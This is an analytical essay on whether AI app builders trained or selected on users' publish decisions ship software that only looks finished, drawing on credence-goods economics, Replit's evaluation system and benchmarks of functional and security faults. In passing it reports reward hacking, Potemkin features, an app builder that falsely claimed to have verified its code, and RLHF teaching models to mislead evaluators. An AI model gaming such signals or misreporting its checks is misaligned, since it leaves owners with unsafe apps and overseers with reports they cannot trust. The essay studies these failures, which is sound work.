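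Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer a remedy, in which the person keeps replacing the proxy so that it contains the attributes she currently cares about most. Her welfare then improves at each step, provided the robot does not waste resources or change the world faster than she can keep up. Cursor does something similar when it changes the reward after discovering a hack. But the person in the model can see the state of every attribute, while a seller with only conversion data cannot see that access rules have become the most urgent problem.

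### Buying from someone who knows more

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines a credence good as one where an expert seller knows more than the buyer about the quality the buyer needs, as a mechanic does when a driver's car has broken down. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck et al.) explains that other economists use the term for goods whose quality is hard to judge even after purchase, such as organic food. A booking site can be a credence good in both senses, since a shop owner who never knew to ask for access rules could run the site for years without finding out that it has none.

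In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, a customer has either a minor or a major problem and cannot tell which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive one fixes both. If the expert sells the expensive treatment to someone with a minor problem, the customer is satisfied and never learns that she overpaid. If he sells the cheap treatment for a major problem, known as undertreatment, the problem remains and she notices.

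Competition and posted prices are enough to keep experts honest if customers are all alike, each stays with the expert who made the diagnosis, and either the expert is liable for undertreatment or the customer can verify which treatment she received. Without liability or verification, experts always provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Customers who don't value a repair highly enough to risk undertreatment stop buying.

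An app builder's customer may have the code, but she can't use it to verify the work if she can't read it. Liability is often difficult or impossible to enforce in markets where buyers can't verify the work, according to *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026). Competition may not help either. It did not appear to discipline the language models that played the experts in the simulated markets of *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025). However, those models set prices and chose treatments according to goals in their prompts, which is unlike building an app.

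Much of the evidence from real markets concerns overtreatment, whereas critics of conversion signals mainly worry about undertreatment. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes an experiment in which a patient who needed no dental work visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 recommended treatment. When computer repair shops in Austria cheated, they mostly billed for too many hours. A company that sells credits could also profit from unnecessary work.

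These models also assume that the expert knows what the customer needs. *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) says this is seldom true in practice. In its laboratory experiment with 576 participants, less accurate diagnoses made appropriate service less common and customers less willing to buy. A coding agent may likewise produce a booking form that loses data without any internal sign that something is wrong, and the engineers who choose between two versions of the agent by publish rate may not know either. The worse version can then win without anyone cheating, as long as its output looks better in the preview.

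### Ten units of effort

A made-up example shows how far a seller's score can diverge from a user's benefit. Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between visible quality v, such as layout and a quick preview, and hidden quality h, such as reliable storage and access rules. The user's benefit is v·h, so a site with no visible quality or no hidden quality is worthless. The agent's publish score is v·h^d, where d measures how much hidden quality affects the decision to publish. A 1% rise in hidden quality raises the score by about d%, while a 1% rise in visible quality raises it by 1%.

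Since h = 10 − v, the logarithm of the score is ln v + d·ln(10 − v). Its slope is 1/v − d/(10 − v), which is zero when 10 − v = d·v. The score is therefore highest when v = 10/(1 + d) and h = 10d/(1 + d). The user's benefit is highest when v = h = 5.

| d | Visible quality v | Hidden quality h | Score compared with an even split | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% higher | 0 |
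| 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 53% higher | 8.3 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 27% higher | 16 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 9% higher | 22.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | The same | 25 |

At d = 0.1, an agent that maximises the publish score beats an evenly balanced one by about 53%, while the user's benefit falls from 25 to about 8.3. At d = 0.5 the user still gets 22.2, and at d = 1 maximising the publish score no longer conflicts with the user's benefit. The top row has the same structure as the case of the contractor who earns a bonus only for punctuality.

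The damage also depends on how much effort the seller shifts from hidden to visible quality. Suppose d is 0.1 and the agent starts from an even split. Shifting one unit of effort raises the score by 17% and reduces the user's benefit by only 4%. If the agent is already at v = 8, shifting enough effort to maximize the score raises it by just 5% and almost halves the user's remaining benefit. An agent that starts at v = 3 improves both the score and the user's benefit as it moves towards 5. A seller could therefore see real gains for users in early experiments and then continue past the point where those gains stop, with the publish score rising throughout.

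Greater capability can hide the problem. An agent with 17.4 units of effort that maximises the score at d = 0.1 gives the user a benefit of 25, the same as an evenly balanced agent with 10 units. If agents improve quickly, users may find each version better than the last and never learn how much of the improvement went into appearances.

The formulas are assumptions, and different ones would give different numbers. In particular, the example assumes that effort improves either visible or hidden quality, when some work improves both.

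### The best reply

The theory does not require d to be small. Its size is an empirical question, and it varies between groups of users. Experienced developers probably have a fairly high d. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that the developers observed did not simply accept whatever an agent produced. Twiss's explanation also implies this, since he thinks training on acceptance went wrong only when less experienced users arrived in large numbers.

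*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' accounts, describes habits that would make d low. Some users accept generated code without checking it. Others run it once and assume it is correct because it runs. Published reports on defects in such code tend to be negative, though *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) rates the evidence as weak.

Sellers and users can raise d. Someone whose first site lost bookings will probably test the second one more carefully. Customers' knowledge also matters in other credence markets. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. They also think a seller's reputation might help even if each customer buys only once. Public reviews can warn later customers, but only about faults that somebody has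 found.

Testing tools could help people who have no experience. *The AI Superstars Who Say a 'Vibe Slop' Crisis Is Coming* (Mims, 2026) reports a claim by the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that it can now test a website as a person would. If an agent makes a booking, looks for it in the database and tells the site's owner that it is missing, she can decide whether to publish based on something she could not have checked herself.

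In the illustration, the user gets half of the maximum benefit when d is about 0.17 and 90% of it when d is about 0.52, so d does not have to be close to 1 for this to work. But each tool raises d only for the faults it looks for, and only if the user acts on what it finds. Lovable's scan of access rules, for example, raises d less when more owners press "Publish anyway" without reading the warning.

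## The case for combining behaviour with checks on the software

A third view is that a seller may use conversion signals to make decisions, provided it checks whether the software works by some means other than the user's reaction. Replit came to this view after trying a benchmark. In a recording from the MLOps Community, James Austin of Replit recalls that the team began by optimising only for its SWE-bench score. But Replit's customers wanted to build their own ideas from scratch rather than fix bugs in existing projects, and the team realised it had been working on what was easy to measure.

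### How Replit decides what to release

According to a Replit blog post of 23 June 2026, the company's current system combines three kinds of measurement with a human decision. Replit expects each measurement to miss things that another will catch. Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026) outlines the post, and ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026) summarises it in detail.

Before release, Replit tests a new version on ViBench, a benchmark it built with Georgian, one of its investors. Each task gives the agent plain-English requirements drawn from an app that a Replit user built. The agent chooses the database, the pages and the layout. A second agent then opens the finished app in a browser and carries out a test plan, such as booking an appointment. It has to explore the app to find the right buttons, because the layout isn't fixed in advance. Other tasks ask for a new feature in an existing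 app, sometimes one that the same model built earlier. Seven of the nine models in the original study did worse when extending their own code, so Replit now also aims for apps that keep working when the user asks for another change.

Replit also runs A/B tests on most changes to its agent. It records whether users continue, what their sessions cost, how they seem to feel and whether they ship anything. Some updates that looked promising offline made real users' behaviour worse. The results can be ambiguous, since a longer run may mean that the agent did more useful work or that it repeated steps without making progress.

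The third measurement is Telescope, which sorts failed sessions into groups. For each session, it assembles the messages, tool calls and errors, and writes a short summary of what went wrong. It then converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar failures lie close together, and looks for dense clusters. Nobody has to define the categories beforehand, so engineers can discover kinds of failure they were not counting.

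An automated loop reads these clusters, drafts a fix, tests it and recommends whether to ship it. Engineers decide which failures deserve attention, maintain the evaluations and approve each release.

### Failures that the averages hid

In one case, Telescope found a small but growing cluster of sessions in which the agent's working environment failed to set up properly from a cold start. The failures occurred in many rare situations and were not obvious in the aggregate metrics. The loop read the affected sessions, wrote a patch and a test, and ran ViBench to confirm that ordinary app building still worked. Engineers approved the change the same day. According to ZenML, user sentiment then recovered.

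An average can hide such a fault. Suppose 20% of users normally publish, and a fault halves that rate for 2% of users. The overall publish rate falls only to 19.8%, which an engineer could easily mistake for random variation.

Braintrust's *How Replit identifies patterns across millions of AI sessions* gives another example, though Braintrust sells the software involved. Replit looked at where new users were dropping out, which helped it locate a problem, and their sessions helped show that many were struggling to add a login to their apps. Luis Héctor Chávez, Replit's chief technology officer, points out that several users may have the same problem without any of them reporting it.

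Clustering still depends on the session containing some sign of a problem. If the bicycle repair shop's site exposes its customers' phone numbers, but the agent and the owner both think the job went well, the session may contain no such sign.

### Success metrics and guardrails

Companies that run online experiments have long had a similar problem. *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) recommends that a company with several measures of success ideally combine them into one overall evaluation criterion. The criterion must respond within the few days or weeks of an experiment, and the company must have reason to believe that raising it causes long-term success.

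Many convenient measures fail the second condition. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (2016) gives the example of a search engine that makes its results worse. People search more because they have not found what they wanted, so the engine's share of all searches rises in the short term. The publish rate could fail in the same way if an agent's apps looked ready before they were.

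A guardrail metric is one that a change must not worsen, even though the change is not meant to improve it. *A dirty dozen* (Dmitriev and colleagues, 2017) explains that Microsoft treats guardrails as a separate class from its evaluation criteria. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses them. In its example, a team tries to increase music listening time, with podcast listening as a guardrail. The change should go ahead only if music listening rises and podcast listening does not fall by more than a set margin.

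### A floor or a price

For an app builder, the same idea becomes a constrained optimisation problem. Let P be a version's publish rate and V its verified pass rate, the share of test apps that work when an independent tester uses them. The seller chooses the version with the highest P among those where V is at least τ, a set minimum. Alternatively, the seller could maximise a weighted sum, P + wV, where w is the weight on working software.

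| Version | Publish rate | Verified pass rate | Weighted sum (w = 0.3) | Meets a minimum of 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 20% | 80% | 44.0 | Yes |
| A | 24% | 74% | 46.2 | No |
| B | 21% | 82% | 45.6 | Yes |

The weighted sum selects version A. At this weight, one extra point of publishing offsets 3.3 points of failure, so A's four-point gain easily outweighs its six-point loss. The constraint rules out A and selects B. A weight above 0.375 would also have favoured B, but at any fixed weight, a large enough rise in publishing can offset a given loss of working software. The constraint prevents this by rejecting any version that falls below the floor, however much publishing rises.

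A floor's weakness is that the seller gets no credit for exceeding it. In the earlier illustration with ten units of effort, where hidden quality barely affected publishing (d = 0.1), the agent that maximised its publish score gave the user a benefit of 8.3 out of a possible 25. If the seller requires at least four units of hidden quality, the agent supplies exactly four and the benefit rises to 24. If the seller requires at least two, the agent supplies exactly two and the benefit rises to 16.

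Guardrails in A/B tests usually compare a new version with the current one, so small losses can add up across releases. If a guardrail allows a one-point loss, ten releases that each lose 0.9 points would all pass, and together they would lose nine points. A seller who wants to prevent this also needs a fixed minimum.

Checks on the software also need a rule for what evidence permits a release. Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* describes a test in which a significant decline counts against release. This test needs no additional users, but a small experiment will miss many real declines. Spotify's stricter test requires evidence that any decline is smaller than a set margin. Suppose 80% of apps work under each version of the agent. The stricter test would then need about 5,000 test apps per version to show that the new version is at most two percentage points worse,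 with a 5% chance of passing a version that is two points worse and an 80% chance of passing an equally good one. With a ten-point margin, it would need about 200. Fewer would be enough if both versions built the same apps, but the ViBench paper covers only 15 applications. A benchmark of that size is suited to catching large failures but not to detecting slow decline.

### Testing the app before the owner sees it

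Replit can use ViBench to measure how well a version of the agent builds a sample of apps, but the results can't establish whether the shop owner's own site works. To check that, the agent has to test the site after building it.

Catasta (2025) reports in *The Three Pillars of Autonomy* that Replit first left testing to its customers and found that they did not want to spend time on it. He also reports that more than 30% of individual features were broken when the agent first connected them. Many were what he calls painted doors, also known as Potemkin interfaces, such as a button that does nothing.

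When the agent building the site decides to check its work, it starts a second agent with a fresh context containing only what the test requires. This tester writes a short program that controls a web browser. On the booking site, the program could request Tuesday at ten, submit the form, reload the page and check that the booking is still there. The tester can also query the database and read the logs, and it uses screenshots where those methods fail. It then sends its final observation to the first agent, which can repair any fault. Replit separated the two jobs because a single agent became confused when its record mixed code changes with clicks. A saved test can run again after every change.

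Self-testing can therefore help even an owner who ignores warnings, because the agent may fix the fault before she sees the preview. If the agent cannot fix it, it can report that the booking disappeared, and she can consider that before publishing.

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models on building web apps from written specifications. Models that used the browser more while building also tended to produce more working software (correlation 0.72), and differences in how long they worked did not explain the correlation. GPT-5.2 used the browser 26.4 times per app and passed 53.5% of the tests, while GPT-5.2-Codex used it 9.4 times and passed 37.9%. Better models may simply test more, so these figures don't show how much a given model would gain from extra testing.

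Testing also costs money. Catasta says Replit's method is roughly ten times cheaper and faster than having a model work through screenshots. Replit tells customers in its documentation that testing adds to their usage costs but often saves them money by avoiding later repairs. Customers pay to look for faults they may not know to worry about, and a seller who tracked only conversion might be tempted to test less.

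### Who can overrule the check

The seller normally chooses the threshold, and small differences in it can matter a great deal. In Vibe Code Bench, an app passes a test if at least 90% of the steps succeed, so a ten-step test of the booking site could pass even if the email to the owner never arrives. That threshold is reasonable for ranking models, but the owner would consider the site broken.

Companies also have to decide what happens when a version fails. Airbnb's system flags about 25 experiments a month for review, and the company eventually stops about five, according to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021). There may have been good reasons to continue the other 20, but a flag evidently starts a discussion and doesn't automatically stop an experiment. Guardrails protect whichever metrics a company chooses. The strictest of Airbnb's three rules sends any statistically significant fall in a chosen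 metric to review, however small, and InfoQ gives revenue as an example of a metric that needs this protection.

Spotify appears to be stricter. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, says the company makes guardrails compulsory and advises teams to define them before seeing results. The 42% of experiments rolled back include changes that merely failed to help, so the figure does not show how often Spotify gives up a real gain because a guardrail worsened. Rydberg calls the decision "a judgment call" when the main metric improves but a guardrail worsens.

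Replit's arrangement also relies on judgement. ZenML describes engineers weighing evidence and accepting risks, but doesn't mention a minimum pass rate for release. The cold-start case was easy because the fix helped users and presumably Replit too. A version that raised publishing by a fifth but failed more ViBench tests would be harder to judge. Replit has not published such a case, so there is little evidence of how its engineers would decide with so much revenue at stake. For a minimum to be binding, someone outside the team that benefits from the release would need to set it and approve any exceptions.

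### A judge with the same blind spots

In Replit's system, language models both write the software and test it. To see how far such testers can be trusted, Tran and colleagues had four models and three people judge the same 18 apps. The people agreed with one another on 89% to 94% of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with them on 86% and GPT-5.2 on only 36%, although GPT-5.2 was among the best at building apps. As a judge, GPT-5.2 cost $0.09 per test, compared with $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a seller trying to save money could easily choose the less reliable judge.

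Replit's evaluator does better, agreeing with human experts on 99% of 1,082 steps (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, *ViBench*, 2026). If errors were independent, a judge with 99% agreement would match a person on every step of a ten-step test about 90% of the time, compared with about 22% for a judge with 86% agreement.

Agreement with people is reassuring about what the judge can see, but the human judges in Tran and colleagues' study also saw only the app's interface, so everyone could miss a security hole. In ViBench, people write the test plans, whereas an agent that tests its own work has to decide what to test. If it forgot about access rules while building the site, it may well forget them again while testing. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes an app builder that claimed at every step to have verified its code,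 yet errors remained, and it took four rounds of outside testing to get a nearly perfect app. This was a single app, but it shows why the seller needs to see the test results and not just the agent's claim to have tested.

Adding a separate security check would help, though it might conflict with the other checks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents in 12 configurations and found that on average less than 10% of their solutions were secure, even though the agents were functionally capable. Giving the agents hints about likely weaknesses improved security by only about three percentage points and reduced functional success by as much as seven. A seller using agents like these who set high minimums for both security and function might have had nothing to release.

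### When the check becomes the goal

Replit runs ViBench about ten times a week as a "gatekeeper", according to Georgian's Vaezipoor in *Vibe Check*. He also hopes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI will use the benchmark to optimise their models. Its top score has already risen from 46% to 88%, though the two scores come from different sets of tasks. Much of that rise is probably real, because newer models are better at building apps. But if developers train on tasks like these, passing them will become weaker evidence of how well models build apps that the benchmark does not cover.

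Even without training, repeated testing can inflate a score. Suppose Replit's automated loop tries 20 equally good fixes, and each score has a standard error of four points. On average, the highest-scoring fix will score about seven points above its true quality. Engineers can correct for this by retesting that fix on apps that the loop has not used.

A minimum score creates less of this pressure than a score to maximise, because a version that has passed gains nothing from scoring higher. The A/B test is another safeguard, since a version that has learned the benchmark's quirks but builds worse apps for customers may lose users who notice. An agent that neglects access rules could still pass both checks, because the test plan might not cover them and the shop owner would probably publish anyway.

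## Can the person who publishes tell whether the software works?

The three positions differ first on how much the bicycle repair shop owner can find out before she publishes. If clicking around the preview would reveal most faults, her decision to publish is decent evidence that the site works. Otherwise, a seller that selects for publishing learns little about correctness. Researchers have counted the faults in generated apps fairly often, but there is less evidence on whether people notice them.

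### Features with nothing behind them

Potemkin interfaces are features that look functional but have nothing behind them, such as a button with no handler (the code that should run when someone clicks), a sales chart filled with invented figures, or a link to a page that doesn't exist. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Server code can have the same gaps, and they are harder to see there.

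Catasta's figure of more than 30% broken features comes from an internal Replit evaluation, which also found at least one broken feature in almost every app. He gave no sample size and did not describe the method. The two findings are consistent, since an app with ten features would have a 97% chance of containing a broken one if each feature failed independently 30% of the time. Both describe the agent's first attempt, before any testing or repair, so they do not show how many broken features reached the public.

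The owner could find a button that does nothing by pressing it, but according to Catasta, users rarely try every button and field, and the broken ones tend to surprise them later.

Other faults can go unnoticed when someone clicks through the app. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) call these silent behavioural failures, where the app runs and gives plausible feedback but does not do what the user wanted. In their example, a shopper enters a promotional code and the page displays "Discount applied!" The software has calculated the lower total but neither displays nor saves it.

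To see how such faults arise, Vir and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each build the same four small web apps. Each system wrote a first version, added a feature, reorganised the code and then modified a feature. The researchers checked every version by hand against expectations they had written beforehand. They found 23 distinct failures, and every app and every system had at least one.

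Some of the failures are much easier for an owner to notice than others. In all three image galleries, clicking on a thumbnail opened the wrong picture, which is hard to miss. Lovable's scheduling app for a workshop lost its speakers and timetable when the page reloaded, so a user would find out only after reloading. All three galleries also stored each favourite by its position in the list. After a reload the gallery still showed favourites, but they could be different pictures, and only someone who remembered their choices would notice.

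It is even harder to notice when an old rule stops working. The scheduling app was supposed to give each speaker only one slot. When a later request allowed several speakers in the same slot, all three systems dropped the one-slot limit. A user who carefully tests each new feature would miss this, because the fault is in something she has already tested.

This was a small study with scripted requests, and no users took part. It shows which faults can get past a quick look, but not how often they do.

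### First results from two benchmarks

ViBench and Vibe Code Bench, which both test finished apps in a browser, offer larger samples.

For ViBench, Zhong and colleagues evaluated nine models across 105 artifacts (finished apps or extensions of existing ones). An artifact counted as a success only if it was fully correct on the first try. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 46% of the time and GPT-5.2 42%. No open-weight model, which anyone can download, exceeded 12%, and some of these models failed completely on as many as 40% of artifacts. The evaluator almost always agreed with human experts, so judging errors can explain only a small part of the low success rates.

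Models did better when they added a feature to a stable codebase that the researchers supplied than when they built an app from scratch. But most did worse when they added features to code they had written themselves, and the rate of complete failure rose sharply. This matters to an app builder's customer because every change she requests builds on the agent's earlier code.

Vibe Code Bench is larger. Tran and colleagues wrote 100 specifications in non-technical language, with 964 tests made up of 10,131 steps, and reserved half of the specifications for the published results. The best of the 16 models they tested, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of the tests. The scoring is more lenient than ViBench's because an app earns credit for each test it passes. Of the apps built by the five best models, 8.8% passed every test and 12.8% passed none.

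Outside services caused particular trouble. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 71% of tests on apps that needed neither email nor payments, but only 30% on the seven apps that needed both. The repair shop's site has to send an email for each booking, and its owner may well try the form without checking her inbox to see whether the email arrived.

Among apps that started, 46.7% of failed tests were caused by a missing feature. Another 20.4% involved signing up, logging in or getting the right role, and only 1.9% involved wrong data or faulty logic on the server. An owner who tried these features would notice most of the failures, partly because the method used a browser agent, which can record only what shows up in a browser.

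In a further 14.8% of failures, the app blocked something it should have allowed, most often because the database's access rules were too strict. Tran and colleagues did not test security, so rules that were too loose did not count as failures. Customers who can't save a booking will complain, but they probably won't know if loose rules expose their phone numbers. Tuning an agent on tests like these, or on complaints, would therefore tend to push it towards looser rules.

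### How far newer models have closed the gap

Those results are already old. By 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had passed 93.8% of the tests on Tran and colleagues' leaderboard, so the share of failed tests had fallen from 38% to about 6% in less than a year. Good results have also become cheap. Meta's Muse Ember scored 83.7% for about five cents an app, compared with almost $12 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

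Vaezipoor reports a similar rise in ViBench's top score, to 88%, with Claude Opus 4.8 in first place by May 2026 and GPT-5.5 just behind. The newer scores cover 24 apps built from scratch, while the original study used 15 apps and included both building new apps and extending existing ones. That change probably didn't inflate the rise, because building from scratch was harder for most models. In November, *Partial Routing* (2026) reported scores between 73 and 88 on 15 ViBench apps, depending on how a lead model divided the work with others.

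A coding agent can now usually build a modest web app whose features work when someone clicks on them. The share of apps free of faults can still be lower than the 94% of tests passed, because Vibe Code Bench has between nine and ten tests per app. If failures were independent, only about 53% of apps would pass all ten tests. The true share is probably higher, because failures cluster in the few apps from Fable 5.2 that still fail most of their tests. The benchmark's 90% threshold for each test raises the scores.

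The harness also affects the score. GPT-5.5 scored 69.9% in OpenHands, the benchmark's usual open-source harness, and 58.2% in Codex, OpenAI's own product. The leaderboard doesn't list Lovable or Replit Agent, so their customers' results could be better or worse than the underlying models' scores.

Tran and colleagues found that stronger models outperformed weaker ones mainly by producing fewer apps that scored zero, the failures no owner could overlook. If that continues, owners will meet fewer faults, but the remaining ones will be harder to notice. An owner whose last five requests worked also has less reason to check the sixth.

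### Faults that no preview shows

Some faults leave the preview looking and behaving as it should. Lovable had a well-known case in 2025. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, explains that most of a Lovable app runs in the visitor's browser and relies on an outside service to store its data. Row-level security protects that data with database rules about which rows each visitor may read or change. If the rules are missing or wrong, an attacker can bypass the app's pages and send requests directly to the database.

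Palmer dates the discovery to 20 March 2025. The official record, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), covers Lovable up to 15 April 2025 and gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to the record, Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app.

That defence depends on the customer knowing there is something to protect. Replit's *Vibe coding* guide gives users a similar job, telling them that "Agent can build, but you decide whether the result works." It offers six questions to ask after each change, such as whether a visitor can complete the main action and whether the page works on a phone, but none of them is about who can read the data.

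Estimates of how many published apps are exposed vary widely. The usual figure for the Lovable flaw comes from a scan of apps that Lovable had showcased, and Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* page repeats it from social media posts. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) covers apps from five builders that all store data with Supabase, a database service.

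The largest scan, by the Israeli security start-up RedAccess, covered public apps and other assets made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. Press accounts differ on its results. Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026) reports about 5,000 apps containing sensitive corporate information. PPC Land's *Vibe-coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data to the open web*, which follows WIRED's account, reports more than 5,000 with essentially no access control, of which close to 2,000 appeared to expose private data.

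| Source | Apps examined | Fault counted | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | 1,645 showcased Lovable apps | Database readable without logging in | 170 (10%) |
| Symbiotic Security | 1,072 apps using Supabase | At least one critical flaw | 173 (16%) |
| Security Boulevard | About 380,000 public apps and other assets | Sensitive corporate information in the open | About 5,000 (1.3%) |
| PPC Land | The same scan | Private data open to anyone with the address | Almost 2,000 (0.5%) |

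Much of the spread comes from differences in the denominators. RedAccess counted every public asset it found, and many of those presumably had no private data to leak. Symbiotic Security looked only at apps with a database. Its headline figure of 98% counts apps with any flaw, and about half of its findings were low-severity or informational. For a site that stores customers' details, roughly 10% seems a fairer guess than 1% or 98%, though none of these samples is random.

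Reading the source code turns up more flaws. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), broken access control was the largest category, with 339 flaws affecting 64% of the apps, though some of these may be hard to exploit from outside. Small apps had fewer flaws each than very large ones (2.1 on average, compared with 12.4) but almost four times as many per thousand lines, so the shop owner can't assume that her site is safe because it is simple.

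In the first two scans, all the affected apps were online. Their owners had already published, and most of them presumably had no idea.

### Working code that isn't secure

Scans of published apps can't show how security changes as models improve, because they mix apps of different ages from different builders. A fixed set of tasks is better for that. Zhao and colleagues built one, called SusVibes, from security flaws that programmers had repaired in open-source Python projects. For each flaw, they went back to the version before the repair and removed the whole feature that contained it. The agent has to write the feature again from a description. The description does not mention the flaw, much as an owner who asks for a login page would not mention the ways to attack one. One set of tests checks that the feature works, and another checks that the old flaw has not returned.

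The benchmark has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness. The agent with the most working solutions used Claude 4 Sonnet. It solved 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure, so 79% of its working solutions had a security flaw.

One task was to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular framework for building websites. The agent's version accepted the right passwords and rejected the wrong ones. But when an account had no usable password, it returned an answer immediately instead of doing the same work as a real check. An attacker could time the replies to work out which usernames existed, though nobody trying the login page by hand would notice the difference.

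Endor Labs, which sells security software, runs an extended version of the benchmark on newer models. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* lists a February 2026 run in which an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 wrote working code for 55.3% of tasks and secure working code for 7.8%. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 87.2% and 37.4% by September. The share of working solutions that were also secure had risen from about 14% to 43%, a large improvement, but 89 of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions still contained the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did about as well, with 41.5% of its working solutions secure.

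The same results allow a rough check on whether learning from user reactions makes a model's code less secure. Composer 2.5 belongs to the family of models that Cursor has trained partly on such reactions. About 19% of its working solutions were secure, compared with 13% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% for GPT-5.5 in the same Cursor harness. Composer's rate is not unusually low, but these models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training.

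These rates are too pessimistic for ordinary work, because every task is one where a human programmer once introduced a security flaw, and most features are less prone to such flaws. For the same reason, the benchmark can't show whether people would do better. It does show that a feature can pass all its functional tests and still be unsafe, and the shop owner's clicking through the software is a much weaker test than those.

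### How well people judge

Even careful human testers sometimes pass broken software and fail working software. The reviewers in Tran and colleagues' study, who mostly agreed with one another, had a written list of steps to follow. Yet Krishnan (2025), in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, notes that the automated tester was often more persistent than people at finding a feature, and correctly passed tests that a person had marked as failed. An owner with no list might likewise abandon a working site because she can't find the right button.

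People who can program can also be poor judges of whether software works. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people with programming experience limited time to judge programs that a model wrote before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for output that people are likely to approve of. After the training, the evaluators accepted more of the wrong programs, although the model had not become better at solving the problems. Its code was harder to read, and its faulty programs were more likely to pass the few tests that the evaluators thought to run.

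The models in that experiment are long out of date, and the programs were short exercises rather than apps. The finding about people is less likely to be outdated. They checked the programs in predictable ways, and a program could pass their checks without being correct.

Professionals can misjudge whether AI tools save them time, which is a simpler question than whether software works. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each task. The developers took longer with AI, although they had expected it to save time and still believed afterwards that it had.

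The slowdown is probably out of date. METR's 2026 follow-up pointed towards a speed-up with newer tools, but METR considered the estimate unreliable, partly because developers were holding back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The gap between how fast developers thought they were and how fast they actually were is more relevant here. If experts can misjudge how long a job took, their satisfaction with the result is weak evidence about subtler things, such as whether the software has faults. However, the trial measured speed, not the detection of faults, so it is only indirect evidence about whether publishers can tell that their software works.

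Neither Wen and colleagues nor METR compared professionals with people who do not code. Zhao and colleagues cite a survey in which programmers with less than a year's experience were much more likely to be optimistic about vibe coding. This may be because beginners notice fewer faults, or because they attempt easier tasks.

A professional developer's advantage over a shop owner probably depends on the fault. Either can notice a button that does nothing. The shop owner may be better at spotting a booking slot that falls in her lunch break, because she knows the business. The developer is more likely to reload the page to see whether a booking was saved, and far more likely to wonder who can read the customer table.

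A professional who knows what to look for may still not look. Haynes points out that nobody can tell which of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions are secure without checking them all. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, an engineer's checks would cost $7,800, compared with $672 for the model. A busy team might reasonably check only some of the solutions, and would then publish any flaws in the rest, much as the shop owner does.

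### Measuring detection directly

An experiment with planted faults would settle more than any of this evidence. Vir and colleagues have already tested machines this way, putting 30 faults into four apps and comparing their own checking tool with three language models. Their tool caught all 30, though it had the advantage of explicit statements of what each app should do. The best model caught 26. A similar experiment could use people in place of the models.

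Researchers could recruit small-business owners and professional developers and give each of them a description and a preview of a booking site. Each participant would be randomly assigned either a sound site or one with a single planted fault, such as a dead button, a booking that vanishes on reload, an email that never arrives, or a customer table that anyone can read. Participants could ask an agent for changes before deciding whether to publish. The researchers would then compare how often people publish the sound site with how often they publish each faulty one.

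The study should not ask participants to look for faults, because people who know that a fault may be there look harder than a busy shop owner would. Participants would still need a reason to care whether the site works, perhaps a payment for every test booking that reaches them. If 80% publish the sound site, about 290 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70% with the faulty site. Detecting a fall to 78% would take about 6,500 per group. The difference could easily be that small for hidden faults. This difference in publishing rates is d in the earlier example of an agent dividing its effort.

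A seller could get a rougher answer from its own records by running an independent tester on a random sample of published and unpublished projects. Suppose 60% of all projects work, and owners publish 25% of the working ones and 20% of the broken ones. Then 65% of published projects work, so publication is only weak evidence that a project works. If owners publish only 5% of the broken ones, the figure rises to 88%.

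This comparison could make owners look more perceptive than they are, because simple projects may be more likely both to work and to go online. Vibe Code Bench's automated evaluation costs $10 to $20 per app, so testing a sample of 1,000 projects would cost at most about $20,000. Someone would also have to turn each user's requests into a test plan. Replit could do the comparison now because it has both an automated tester and a record of what its users publish.

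## What models learn when user reactions are the reward

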